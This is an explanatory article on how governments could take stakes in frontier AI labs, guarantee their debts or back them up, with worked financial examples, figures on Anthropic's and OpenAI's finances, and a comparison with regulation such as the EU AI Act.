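# Government stakes and guarantees for frontier AI labs, and how they differ from regulation

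## What are frontier AI labs, and how are they financed?

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude; others include Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Governments can influence these companies in two broad ways. They can regulate them by setting binding rules for every company in a defined class, with penalties for breach. They can also put public money at risk by holding shares in the labs, guaranteeing their debts or promising to rescue them. The cost of this second approach would depend on how the labs pay for their work and to whom they owe money.

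Computing is the labs' largest expense. Training a model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and every answer to a customer takes more chip time. The journalist Tully (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and earned $11.6 billion in revenue. Two quarters earlier, it had earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. Labs reserve much of this capacity years ahead, before they know what customers will pay, and they need outside money to cover the gap between spending and revenue.

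Some labs are part of large, profitable companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, employs its own AI researchers. Advertising funds much of their research. Nobody can buy shares in Google DeepMind alone, so a government that wanted a stake in it would have to take one in Alphabet. OpenAI and Anthropic have no large, profitable parent company, so all their funding must come from customers, investors and lenders.

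xAI used to be in the same position. It lost $6.4 billion from operations on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Its owner is now SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June 2026, by the account in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so xAI can draw on a parent's funds, though not on profits of Alphabet's size.

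### Where the money comes from

A company that sells new shares gives buyers part ownership and doesn't promise to repay them. Buyers gain if the company prospers and can lose their whole investment if it fails. Anthropic raised $65 billion this way from private investors in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion. Investors have also used convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares on agreed terms. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and the notes are now converting into nonvoting preferred shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an analysis that pieces together the company's finances from other firms' filings.

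A company that borrows through bank loans or bonds, which are loans divided into pieces that investors can trade, owes interest and repayment on fixed dates whether or not business is good. A missed payment can push it into bankruptcy. Lenders usually want steady profits or property they can seize, and a young lab has little of either. Much of the borrowing behind frontier AI therefore appears in the accounts of other companies.

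Data-centre leases are one reason. A developer finds the land and electricity, borrows to build, and rents the finished site to a lab for many years. Cape Fear Advisors cite a twenty-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts at the developer TeraWulf's campus in Kentucky, for delivery across 2027 and 2028. In such a lease, the developer owes any construction debt but needs the tenant's rent to service it.

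A lab can also buy the use of chips that someone else owns and runs, under contracts that vary widely in how easily they can be cancelled. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX, the owner of its rival xAI, $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, a total of up to $45 billion, according to SpaceX's prospectus as reported by the investment site inter.capital. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic's firm obligation is only about three months' payments, or $3.75 billion. Tully counted $630 billion across seven of Anthropic's computing contracts and equipment leases. Of that, 70%, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable, and Anthropic must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity.

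In a more elaborate version, a separate company owns the chips and leases them to the lab. Cape Fear Advisors describe one such company, which bought chips from Google and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip maker Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying rent and the leasing company could not pay its lenders, Broadcom would owe them up to $29 billion. Repayment of the other $6 billion would depend on what the chips could still be leased or sold for. Private companies therefore already provide the kind of guarantee that some people want from governments.

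Suppliers also buy shares in their customers. Alongside its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of shares to Advanced Micro Devices, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Each sells chips, memory or computing capacity to the AI industry. Suppliers also invested in the May funding round, which included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier, $5 billion of it from Amazon. The announcement also described new agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and five more from Google and Broadcom.

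Some of the money that suppliers invest in a lab comes back to them as revenue. A supplier buys shares in the lab, the lab pays the supplier for computing capacity, and the supplier records a sale. Both have ordinary commercial reasons to do this, since the lab gets funding from an investor willing to wait for returns and the supplier secures a very large customer. The risk is that the lab's own customers cut their spending. An outside investor would then lose the value of its shares, but a supplier could also lose the money the lab owes it and its future orders, all within the same few months.

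### Who loses first

When a company cannot pay its debts, bankruptcy law ranks the claims on it. Secured lenders have first claim on the proceeds of particular property, such as chips or buildings. Among the other claimants, unsecured lenders and unpaid suppliers come first, then preferred shareholders, and finally ordinary shareholders, who are therefore the first to lose money.

Suppose a lab fails owing $40 billion in loans secured on its chips and $60 billion to unsecured creditors. If the chips sell for $40 billion and everything else for $15 billion, the secured lenders recover all their money, the unsecured creditors get 25 cents on the dollar, and the shareholders get nothing. But AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. If the chips sold for only $25 billion, the secured lenders would claim the missing $15 billion alongside the unsecured creditors. The $15 billion from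 the other assets would then be split among $75 billion of claims, or 20 cents on the dollar. In total, the secured lenders would recover $28 billion of their $40 billion, and the unsecured creditors $12 billion of their $60 billion.

When an investor's notes convert into preferred stock, the investor moves back in the order of repayment. Amazon was one of Anthropic's lenders while it held notes. As a preferred shareholder, it ranks behind every creditor in exchange for a share of the gains.

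A long-term "non-cancellable" contract offers less protection if the customer goes bankrupt. US law lets a bankrupt company abandon a lease or supply contract. The other party can claim damages, but generally as an unsecured creditor, and for buildings the law limits a landlord's claim for future rent to three years' worth at most. A developer that borrowed against twenty years of rent would still owe its own lenders in full. The losses from a failed lab would therefore reach data-centre owners, chip suppliers and their banks, including some that never lent to the lab.

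### Anthropic and OpenAI at the end of 2026

Anthropic has completed its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the general public. Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders who sold received the rest. CBS News reported $81.3 billion because it left out the extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy. Both totals exceed the previous IPO record, set by SpaceX.

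The price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). That was above the company's offer range but below the $1.8 to $2.0 trillion that Tully had described as the expectation in October. The stock closed at just over $97, a gain of 17%, on a day when American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Including the suppliers' purchase, investors paid $119.5 billion for roughly 8% of the company. They got little say in running it, because special classes of share leave control with the founders and a trust (Anthropic, 2026, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*).

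Anthropic made its accounts public in its S-1, the document that a company files with the US securities regulator before it lists. They show a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but this figure is a poor measure of the company's finances because nearly all of it came from the convertible notes. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed to the noteholders, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash over those six months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

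Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, twelve times the figure of a year earlier. But *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly growth dropped from about 144% to 47%. An operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic chiefly blamed computing bought on short contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long ones. The quarter also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

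Nolan put Anthropic's commitments at about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, a wider count than Tully's $630 billion. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The listing and the sale to suppliers added about $118 billion before fees. Together these would cover some 30% of all the commitments, or 60% of the $441 billion in Tully's count that Anthropic cannot cancel. The rest has to come from future customers or investors. If, for illustration, the $895.4 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic can meet its contracts comfortably if it keeps growing at anything like its recent rate, but it could not meet them for long if growth stopped now.

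OpenAI has not yet gone public. It filed for an IPO on 8 June 2026, a week after Anthropic (The Straits Times, *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic*, 2026). The filing was confidential, which lets the regulator review the company's accounts before the public sees them, and OpenAI had not made a final decision on timing (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). It has since moved the listing to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Meanwhile, it is seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but it lowered both targets because investors were less interested than it expected.

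OpenAI has no public prospectus, so its figures come mostly from leaks to the press and deserve more caution than Anthropic's. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months before and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Annualised revenue projects a year's sales from a recent period, so it exceeds the past year's actual sales by more when a company is still growing than when its growth has stalled, and it can't replace a year's accounts. OpenAI's operating loss for its latest reported quarter was $13.5 billion. Internal documents that Lichtenberg cited in June had projected a loss of $14 billion for all of 2026.

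At an operating loss of $4.5 billion a month, the $20 billion that OpenAI is trying to raise would last less than four and a half months. The cash may last longer, because operating losses usually include some costs paid in shares. Even so, OpenAI depends on new investors in a way that Anthropic currently does not. Their valuations hardly reflect this difference. Investors valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, and OpenAI is seeking a valuation of 25 times.

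### The cloud companies behind them

Most of the data centres belong to or serve a few much larger firms. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (*Fortune*, October 2026) put planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. These plans total as much as $740 billion, nearly eleven times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace.

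These companies have large profits from other businesses, but they too now rely on outside money. In mid-2026, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). Buyers of those bonds have a claim on the whole of Amazon or Alphabet, so they are far safer than a lender to a lab alone. But they are still financing buildings and chips whose value depends partly on whether a handful of labs can pay for them.

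Just after President Trump spoke of taking public stakes in the labs, Lichtenberg called a share in companies with such losses "a bailout in a blazer". The description fits a cash injection into OpenAI better than a holding in Anthropic. At the offer price, 1% of Anthropic was worth $15 billion, and the first day of trading added about $2.5 billion to it. The description also combines two decisions that a government can make separately: whether to own part of these companies so that the public shares in such gains, and whether to bear some of the losses if revenue does not keep up with the contracts, or leave them to the shareholders, lenders and suppliers who took the risk.

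## How do a government stake, a guarantee and a backstop work?

A government stake gives the public a claim on a lab's future value. Under a guarantee, the government must repay the lab's lenders if the lab can't. Other arrangements exist, and one deal can combine several. US agencies already use equity investments, loans, revenue sharing and voting rights in deals with private firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). These arrangements differ in what the company receives, what the state gets back, who bears the loss if the company fails, and how much control the state gains.

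### Shares, warrants and vetoes

A government that buys new shares puts cash into the company. Suppose a lab worth $90 billion sells $10 billion of new shares to the state. The lab is now worth $100 billion, counting the new cash, and the state owns 10% of it. If the lab's value doubles, the state's shares are worth $20 billion. If the lab fails, the state probably loses its whole $10 billion, like the other shareholders. Ordinary shares usually carry votes, so the state also gets some influence over who sits on the board. If the government instead buys shares from existing holders, the money goes to them and not to the lab.

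In *Evaluating a new tool*, the policy analyst Datta argues that government share purchases suit companies that must invest for many years before they have steady revenue, because interest on loans would drain their cash. Datta sees a weaker case for buying shares in an established company that can already sell them to private investors. By that test, Anthropic hardly needs government money after its November listing, while OpenAI might find it useful.

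A donated share brings the company no cash. Suppose a lab with 95 million shares creates 5 million more and gives them to a public fund. The fund now owns 5% of the lab, and each existing holder's stake shrinks by a twentieth. If the lab is worth $1 trillion, those holders have given up $50 billion in total, but the lab has no new money for chips. The state paid nothing for the shares, so it can't lose an investment, though it can lose dividends it has come to rely on. A law that forced companies to hand over shares would also bring them no cash. In either case, Congress would have to choose an agency to hold the shares, as the American Action Forum's *AI* points out.

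A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. If the state holds warrants on 100 million shares at $50 each and the market price rises to $80, it can pay $5 billion for shares worth $8 billion. If the price falls to $30, the state doesn't use the warrants and loses only what it gave for them. The company receives the $5 billion only if the state uses the warrants, and the other shareholders bear the cost of the discount. Warrants carry no votes until the holder uses them to buy shares. Governments usually take warrants in return for other help, and many recent US "stakes" are warrants attached to loans, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy*.

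A golden share gives the state a veto over named decisions and may have no economic value. The company receives no money for it, and the state neither gains nor loses as the company's value changes. The US government obtained such a veto over U.S. Steel. Datta doubts that some of the decisions it covers, such as moving jobs, have much to do with national security. At an AI lab, a government could reserve a veto over a foreign takeover or the transfer of models abroad. But a veto can only block what a lab wants to do, so it can't make the lab run a safety test or spend more on security.

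### Loans, guarantees and other support

In a direct loan, the state lends the money itself. It earns no more than the agreed interest but can lose everything it lent. This imbalance, which Datta describes as "capped upside but complete downside", is the usual argument for also asking for warrants. A lender gets no votes, but it can write covenants into the contract, which are promises by the borrower to do or avoid certain things, such as keeping a minimum amount of cash or paying no dividends.

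With a loan guarantee, a bank or a group of bond investors lends the money, and the state promises to pay them if the lab does not. The lab gets a lower interest rate, and the state can charge a fee and insist on covenants. The state bears the loss on the part of the loan it has guaranteed. The US Department of Energy runs a large guarantee programme for energy projects. If a borrower defaults, the lender can demand the unpaid principal and interest from the government. Under the U.S. Code, the government must then pay unless it finds that there was no default or that the borrower has remedied it.

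A backstop need not cover every dollar of loss. For example, a state could promise to absorb only losses beyond the first $2 billion. If losses reached $6 billion, the state would bear $4 billion and the lenders $2 billion. A backstop could also cover one particular risk. Google did this for the data-centre developer TeraWulf by backing $3.2 billion of the rent that a tenant, the AI cloud company Fluidstack, had agreed to pay. In return, Google received warrants for about 14% of TeraWulf, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack*. Investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for the resulting $3.2 billion of bonds, even though rating agencies rated them below investment grade, as reported in Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025).

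Broadcom has guaranteed debt behind chips that Anthropic leases, and it is also supporting a larger deal with the same structure. In October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged $63 billion to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment for Anthropic (KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*). *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원* (황, 2026) reports that Broadcom is supporting the equipment's residual value, meaning what it will be worth after some years of use. The support matches the $43.5 billion of senior loans, which are repaid before the junior ones. But the companies haven't disclosed when Broadcom would have to pay, so its promise may cover much less than a full guarantee of those loans would.

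Under a purchase commitment, the state agrees in advance to buy a product, such as computing capacity or the use of a model. The lab gets future revenue, which it can show to lenders, and the state gets the service. The state may end up paying for something it doesn't need or could buy for less elsewhere. If it promised to spend $1 billion a year on computing and market prices then fell by 40%, it would overpay by $400 million a year. The state controls only what the contract specifies, such as security standards for the service.

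A tax credit reduces the tax a company owes. With a 25% credit, a lab that builds a $4 billion data centre owes $1 billion less. A lab without taxable profits gains nothing right away unless the credit is refundable, which means the government pays it out in cash. The government gets no shares or repayment in return, though it can attach conditions. If the lab later fails, its shareholders and lenders bear the further losses. A tax credit is usually open to every company that meets the conditions, whereas a government negotiates most of the other arrangements with one company at a time.

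### What a $10 billion guarantee costs and saves

Suppose a lab borrows $10 billion for five years. There is a 20% chance that it will default, and its lenders would then recover 40% of what it owes. If the state guarantees the whole loan, its expected loss is

20% × 60% × $10 billion = $1.2 billion.

The state would never actually lose $1.2 billion. Four times out of five it would lose nothing, and once it would lose $6 billion.

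If the guarantee lowers the lab's interest rate from 10% to 5%, the lab saves $0.5 billion a year, or $2.5 billion over five years. These rates are close to market rates in late 2026. Blackstone agreed to take $9 billion of junior debt in the Anthropic financing at 10% interest, according to the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 in *Anthropic也要付10%高息，AI债市怎么了？* (2026). A comparable deal in June had cost about 8.5%. Investors treat debt with a full federal guarantee as nearly equal to the government's own debt, and the Chinese journalist 董 reports in *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债！美国债市“挤爆了”* that ten-year US Treasury bonds yielded 5.31% in October. A guaranteed rate of 5% is therefore slightly too low for a ten-year loan at that time.

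The saving of $2.5 billion is more than twice the expected loss. Part of the difference is timing, since money saved in five years is worth less than money saved today, and a lab that fails early stops saving. To allow for this, suppose a private lender wants a 10% return. Without the guarantee, it would pay about $8.1 billion for the lab's promise to pay 5% interest for five years and then repay $10 billion. With the guarantee, lenders would pay the full $10 billion, so the guarantee is worth about $1.9 billion to the lab, which is still $0.7 billion more than the expected loss.

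The remaining gap exists mainly because lenders charge more than their average loss. An expected loss of $1.2 billion over five years is 2.4% of the loan a year, but the lenders in the example charge five percentage points a year for the risk. A lab is most likely to default during a slump in the whole AI industry, when many of its lenders' other investments are also losing value, and lenders demand extra return for the risk of losses at such times. A bond manager at the investment firm T. Rowe Price warned that AI debt increasingly depends on a small group of companies and on the same investment cycle, even when different firms issue it.

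Lenders also charge more when they already hold a lot of similar debt. The head of leveraged finance at MetLife Investment Management told 财联社 that borrowers' finances had not changed over the past year, and that the problem was another year and a half of new debt still to come. A guarantee would open the loan to investors who normally buy government bonds, so part of the lab's saving may be a real gain. But most of the saving exists because taxpayers have taken on a risk that lenders would otherwise charge for. If the lab defaulted, the government would probably have to pay the $6 billion in a year when tax revenue was also falling.

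These results depend heavily on the assumed odds. If the chance of default were 40% and obsolete chips reduced the recovery to 20%, the expected loss would rise to $3.2 billion, more than five years of savings at the original rates. Private lenders who knew this would also charge well over 10% interest.

### How the US budget records the cost

The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 requires agencies to estimate the lifetime cost of a loan or guarantee at the start. For a guarantee, the U.S. Code defines the cost as the present value of the government's expected payments on defaults, minus the fees and recoveries it expects to collect. Present value is what future sums are worth today, calculated using an interest rate called the discount rate. The Act sets the discount rate equal to the rate on Treasury securities of similar maturity.

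If the lab in the example could default only at the end of the fifth year, and Treasury securities paid 5%, the expected loss of $1.2 billion would have a present value of $0.94 billion, or 9.4% of the loan. That amount is the credit subsidy. Under the U.S. Code, an agency generally can't guarantee the loan until Congress has appropriated money for the subsidy. Congress doesn't have to appropriate the full $10 billion. If the estimate proves too low, the Act provides permanent funding for the difference, so the government can pay the extra losses without a new vote.

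By contrast, the budget counts the full purchase price of shares as spending, although the state owns something valuable afterwards. An appropriation of $10 billion could therefore buy $10 billion of shares or support more than $100 billion of guarantees on the terms above. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that this pushes agencies towards loans and guarantees even where shares would suit the purpose better. It cites the US International Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that invests mainly abroad, whose use of shares has fallen every year since 2022 as pressure on its budget has grown.

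The Act's method also leaves out the extra return that private lenders demand for bearing the risk of losses in bad times. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, therefore also publishes "fair-value" figures based on what a private investor would charge. In the example, the fair-value cost is the $1.9 billion calculated above, about twice the official subsidy. For commercial loans, CBO usually uses a different method to estimate fair value, multiplying the expected losses by a factor that reflects how investors price risk and then discounting at Treasury rates. A factor of two would give nearly the same answer here.

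CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* projects $1.9 trillion in new federal loans and guarantees that year. They would save the government $15.3 billion over their lifetime under the Act's rules, but cost it $51.9 billion at fair value. For commercial loans, the category closest to a loan to an AI lab, the average subsidy is 0.1% under the Act and 8.4% at fair value.

The gap matters most when an agency describes a guarantee as free. The Energy Department's programme lets borrowers pay the official subsidy cost themselves. If the lab in the example paid a fee of $0.94 billion, the budget would show no cost, but the lab would receive a guarantee worth nearly $1 billion more than it paid.

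A government deciding whether to guarantee a lab's debt needs to know what it is giving away, and the fair-value figure is the better guide to that, particularly when the losses would come in a slump. The official method still has a sound purpose, because deficit projections should match the cash the government pays and collects, and CBO accepts that the Act's estimates do so on average over the long run.

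### Guarantees that nobody has signed

An implicit guarantee exists when lenders expect a government rescue that no law or contract requires. The lab benefits because its lenders accept a lower interest rate. In the example, if lenders thought a rescue was 50% likely, they would expect to lose $0.6 billion instead of $1.2 billion. If the rate fell halfway, to 7.5%, the lab would save $0.25 billion a year.

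The state receives nothing in return. It can't charge a fee for a promise it denies making, and without a contract it can't impose covenants. It can also still refuse a rescue, leaving the lenders to bear the loss. Credit subsidy estimates cover only formal loans and guarantees, so the expectation of a rescue does not appear in the budget.

The accounting for a company's guarantees can be disputed even when the government controls the company. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are under federal control, and the Congressional Budget Office counts their guarantees as government commitments, but the administration accounts for them differently. The two companies are expected to issue $1.0 trillion in guarantees in 2027.

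### Why a guaranteed borrower may gamble

A guarantee may lead the lab to take more risk, because someone else will bear part of the loss. This tendency is called moral hazard, and the calculations so far don't account for it.

Suppose a lab owes $10 billion and must choose between two plans. A cautious plan would make the company worth $12 billion for certain. A gamble, such as spending everything on one enormous training run, would make it worth $20 billion with a 40% chance and $4 billion otherwise. On average the gamble is worth

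40% × $20 billion + 60% × $4 billion = $10.4 billion,

which is $1.6 billion less than the cautious plan.

The shareholders, however, do better with the gamble. Under the cautious plan, they keep $2 billion after the lab repays its debt. Under the gamble, they keep $10 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, for an average of $4 billion. The guarantor has to pay $6 billion whenever the gamble fails, so it expects to lose $3.6 billion. That loss covers the shareholders' average gain of $2 billion and the $1.6 billion that the gamble wastes on average.

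Any heavily indebted company faces this temptation, with or without a guarantee. But private lenders who expected the gamble would have to demand a repayment of $19 billion to get back $10 billion on average, because they would be repaid in full only 40% of the time and would get $4 billion otherwise. That would leave the shareholders with an average of only $0.4 billion. They would do better to sign a contract that ruled out the gamble, borrow on ordinary terms and keep their $2 billion. A full guarantee removes this pressure, since the lenders get their money back whichever plan the lab chooses.

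Shareholders are also less tempted to gamble when they have more to lose. If the same lab owed only $2 billion, it could repay its lenders even after a failed gamble. The shareholders would keep $10 billion under the cautious plan and an average of $8.4 billion under the gamble, so they would choose caution. A guarantee is therefore most dangerous when a lab's shares have already lost most of their value, which is also when the lab is most likely to ask for one.

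### How a state can protect itself

A government can attach conditions to a guarantee to make the gamble less attractive or to collect some payment for the risk. The table shows several of these conditions applied to the same lab, assuming that shareholders pay any fee with their own money and that the state gets its shares for free.

| Protection | Shareholders' average gain: cautious plan | Shareholders' average gain: gamble | Plan they prefer | State's average gain or loss |
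| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $2.0bn | $4.0bn | Gamble | −$3.6bn |
| Covenant against the gamble | $2.0bn | Not allowed | Cautious | $0 |
| Flat fee of $1.2bn | $0.8bn | $2.8bn | Gamble | −$2.4bn |
| Fee of $3.6bn for the gamble only | $2.0bn | $0.4bn | Cautious | $0 |
| $4bn of outside collateral | $2.0bn | $1.6bn | Cautious | $0 |
| 20% public stake without votes | $1.6bn | $3.2bn | Gamble | −$2.8bn |

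A flat fee brings in money but doesn't affect the choice of plan, because the shareholders have paid it either way. The $1.2 billion in the table would have been the right price for the earlier loan, which had a 20% chance of default. The gamble raises that chance to 60%, so the fee covers only a third of the expected loss. A fee that rises with risk can change the lab's choice if the state can tell which plan the lab is following. The Department of Energy proposed a risk-based fee for its own guarantees after running the programme for some years.

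If the state takes the lab's own chips as collateral, it ranks ahead of other creditors. This doesn't discourage the gamble in the example, because the $4 billion left after a failure already includes the chips. Collateral from outside the lab can discourage it. If a parent company pledged $4 billion of its other assets, it would lose them in 60% of cases, an average loss of $2.4 billion. A pledge of less than about $3.3 billion would be too small to change the decision.

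The Energy Department's rules show how a government can write such protections into law. The guarantee may not exceed 80% of a project's cost, so someone else must fund the rest, and no other lender may rank ahead of the guaranteed loan. The loan must be repaid before 90% of the asset's useful life has passed, which for chips that last five years would mean within four and a half. The Department of Energy (2009) noted, when proposing changes to its rules, that the contract must also give the government access to the patents and technology needed to finish and run a failed project. For an AI lab, a similar clause might have to cover the models, which would raise security questions that don't arise with a power plant.

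A 20% public stake recovers a little of the state's loss but leaves the gamble twice as profitable as the cautious plan for the other shareholders. The state would need a 90% stake for its share of the gains to cover its $3.6 billion expected loss. Warrants work better in principle because they give the state only the gains above a set price. Suppose they let the state buy shares at their value under the cautious plan, which is $2 billion for all the shares together. If the gamble succeeded, the shares would be worth $10 billion, and the state would take part of the $8 billion increase. The state would still need warrants on more than 62.5% of the shares before the other shareholders preferred the cautious plan.

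Warrants are more useful as payment for risk. Suppose the state in the earlier example received warrants to buy $5 billion of shares at today's price. If the shares were worth 30% more whenever the lab survived, the warrants would bring in $1.5 billion in 80% of cases. The average would be $1.2 billion, the same as the expected loss. This would fairly compensate taxpayers for the average loss, but not for the extra risk of losing money in a slump.

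Owning shares can also give a government the wrong incentive. If it held 20% of the lab in the table and had guaranteed nothing, it would gain $0.4 billion from the cautious plan and an average of $0.8 billion from the gamble, so it would favour the gamble like any other shareholder. If it had also guaranteed the debt, it would have good reason to stop the gamble, but a minority holding might not give it the votes to do so. It would then need a golden share that covered such decisions, or a covenant.

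Covenants deal with the problem most directly, but they work only if the state can describe the forbidden risk and detect it. A limit on new computing contracts is fairly easy to check, while a ban on reckless research would be nearly impossible to enforce. Enforcement is also costly for the guarantor, since calling a default over a broken covenant may oblige it to pay the lenders at once. A government facing a $6 billion bill would be tempted to overlook the breach and hope the lab recovers. The Federal Credit Reform Act limits this somewhat, because Congress must first provide the money if an agency wants to relax a guarantee's terms in a way that raises its estimated cost.

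## How do stakes and guarantees differ from regulation?

A regulator's power over a lab comes from law, and the lab must obey whether or not it has taken public money. A shareholder's or guarantor's power normally comes from an agreement and is limited by its terms. A government that wants labs to test their models before release can pass a rule that applies to all of them, or it can offer one lab something in return for agreeing to test.

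People also use "stake" more loosely to mean a say in how AI develops. *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he was uncomfortable with private companies building AI and suggested joint governance rather than sole government control. A government can get that kind of stake by regulating the labs, without owning shares in them.

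| | Regulation | Government stake | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of authority | Public law | Usually a contract or gift; a law could compel it | Contract, under a law that allows the spending |
| Who is covered | Every company in a defined class | Chosen companies | Chosen borrowers |
| What the state gains | Compliance, and fines for breaches | Part of the company's value, and any votes | Fees and covenants |
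| Lab's cost of capital | Often rises slightly | Falls if the state pays more than private investors would | Falls, sometimes by half |
| Effect on rivals | Same duties, but heavier for small firms | Rivals lack the state's money | Rivals pay more to borrow |
| Procedure and court review | Usually a public draft and a right to challenge | Mostly private talks; few outsiders can sue | Mostly private talks; courts settle contract disputes |
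| Duration | Until the state changes the rule | Until the state sells | Until the lab repays the loan |
| If the lab fails | The state loses no investment | The shares are probably worthless | The state pays the lenders |

Suppose two labs each owe $10 billion at 10% interest. A rule that makes each of them spend $100 million a year on safety tests gives neither an advantage over the other. If the state guarantees one lab's debt and its interest rate falls to 5%, that lab saves $500 million a year while its rival saves nothing. Lenders may also charge the rival more, because it now competes with a company that can borrow at a lower rate.

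Rules also burden some companies more than others. The same $100 million would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, but 10% for a start-up earning $1 billion. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the costliest duties only to the most capable models. Regulation can also make capital cheaper in one respect, because investors who know the rules in advance have less reason to charge for the risk that an official will suddenly take a lab's best product off the market.

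A government can change a rule without the labs' consent, though this may take years, but it normally can't do the same with a guarantee it has already signed. Its bargaining power is greatest before it commits the money, and a covenant may not cover a danger that first appears in a model trained after the signing. The public also has less chance to object to a deal than to a rule, since US law lets agencies sign loans and contracts without first publishing a draft for comment.

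### What the EU can do without owning anything

The European Union's AI Act gives officials extensive powers over labs in which they have invested nothing. It covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, the rules apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The definition of a provider includes public authorities, so state ownership wouldn't exempt a lab that sold its models in Europe.

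The labs' duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. A lab must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's FAQ. The lab must also assess and reduce the model's "systemic risks", which are dangers large enough to affect the public across the EU.

The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a lab. If the documents don't show whether the lab is complying, it can evaluate the model itself. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission request access to the model through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses, or through other means, including source code. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. An ordinary shareholder has no comparable right.

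Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the lab comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the lab doesn't do as requested, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a lab with annual revenue of $68 billion, Anthropic's pace in the third quarter, the maximum fine of 3% comes to $2.0 billion, or eleven days' sales. But the fine is based on the previous year's turnover. If a lab has grown tenfold since then, which is realistic as Anthropic has recently grown even faster, the maximum is only 0.3% of its current revenue, or about one day's sales. The fine alone is therefore a weak threat to a fast-growing lab, though a company with European customers and staff has other reasons not to defy the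 Commission.

The lab also has legal protection. The Commission must send the lab its preliminary findings and let it respond before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Recital 169, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, confirms that the court can review every decision the Commission takes under the law.

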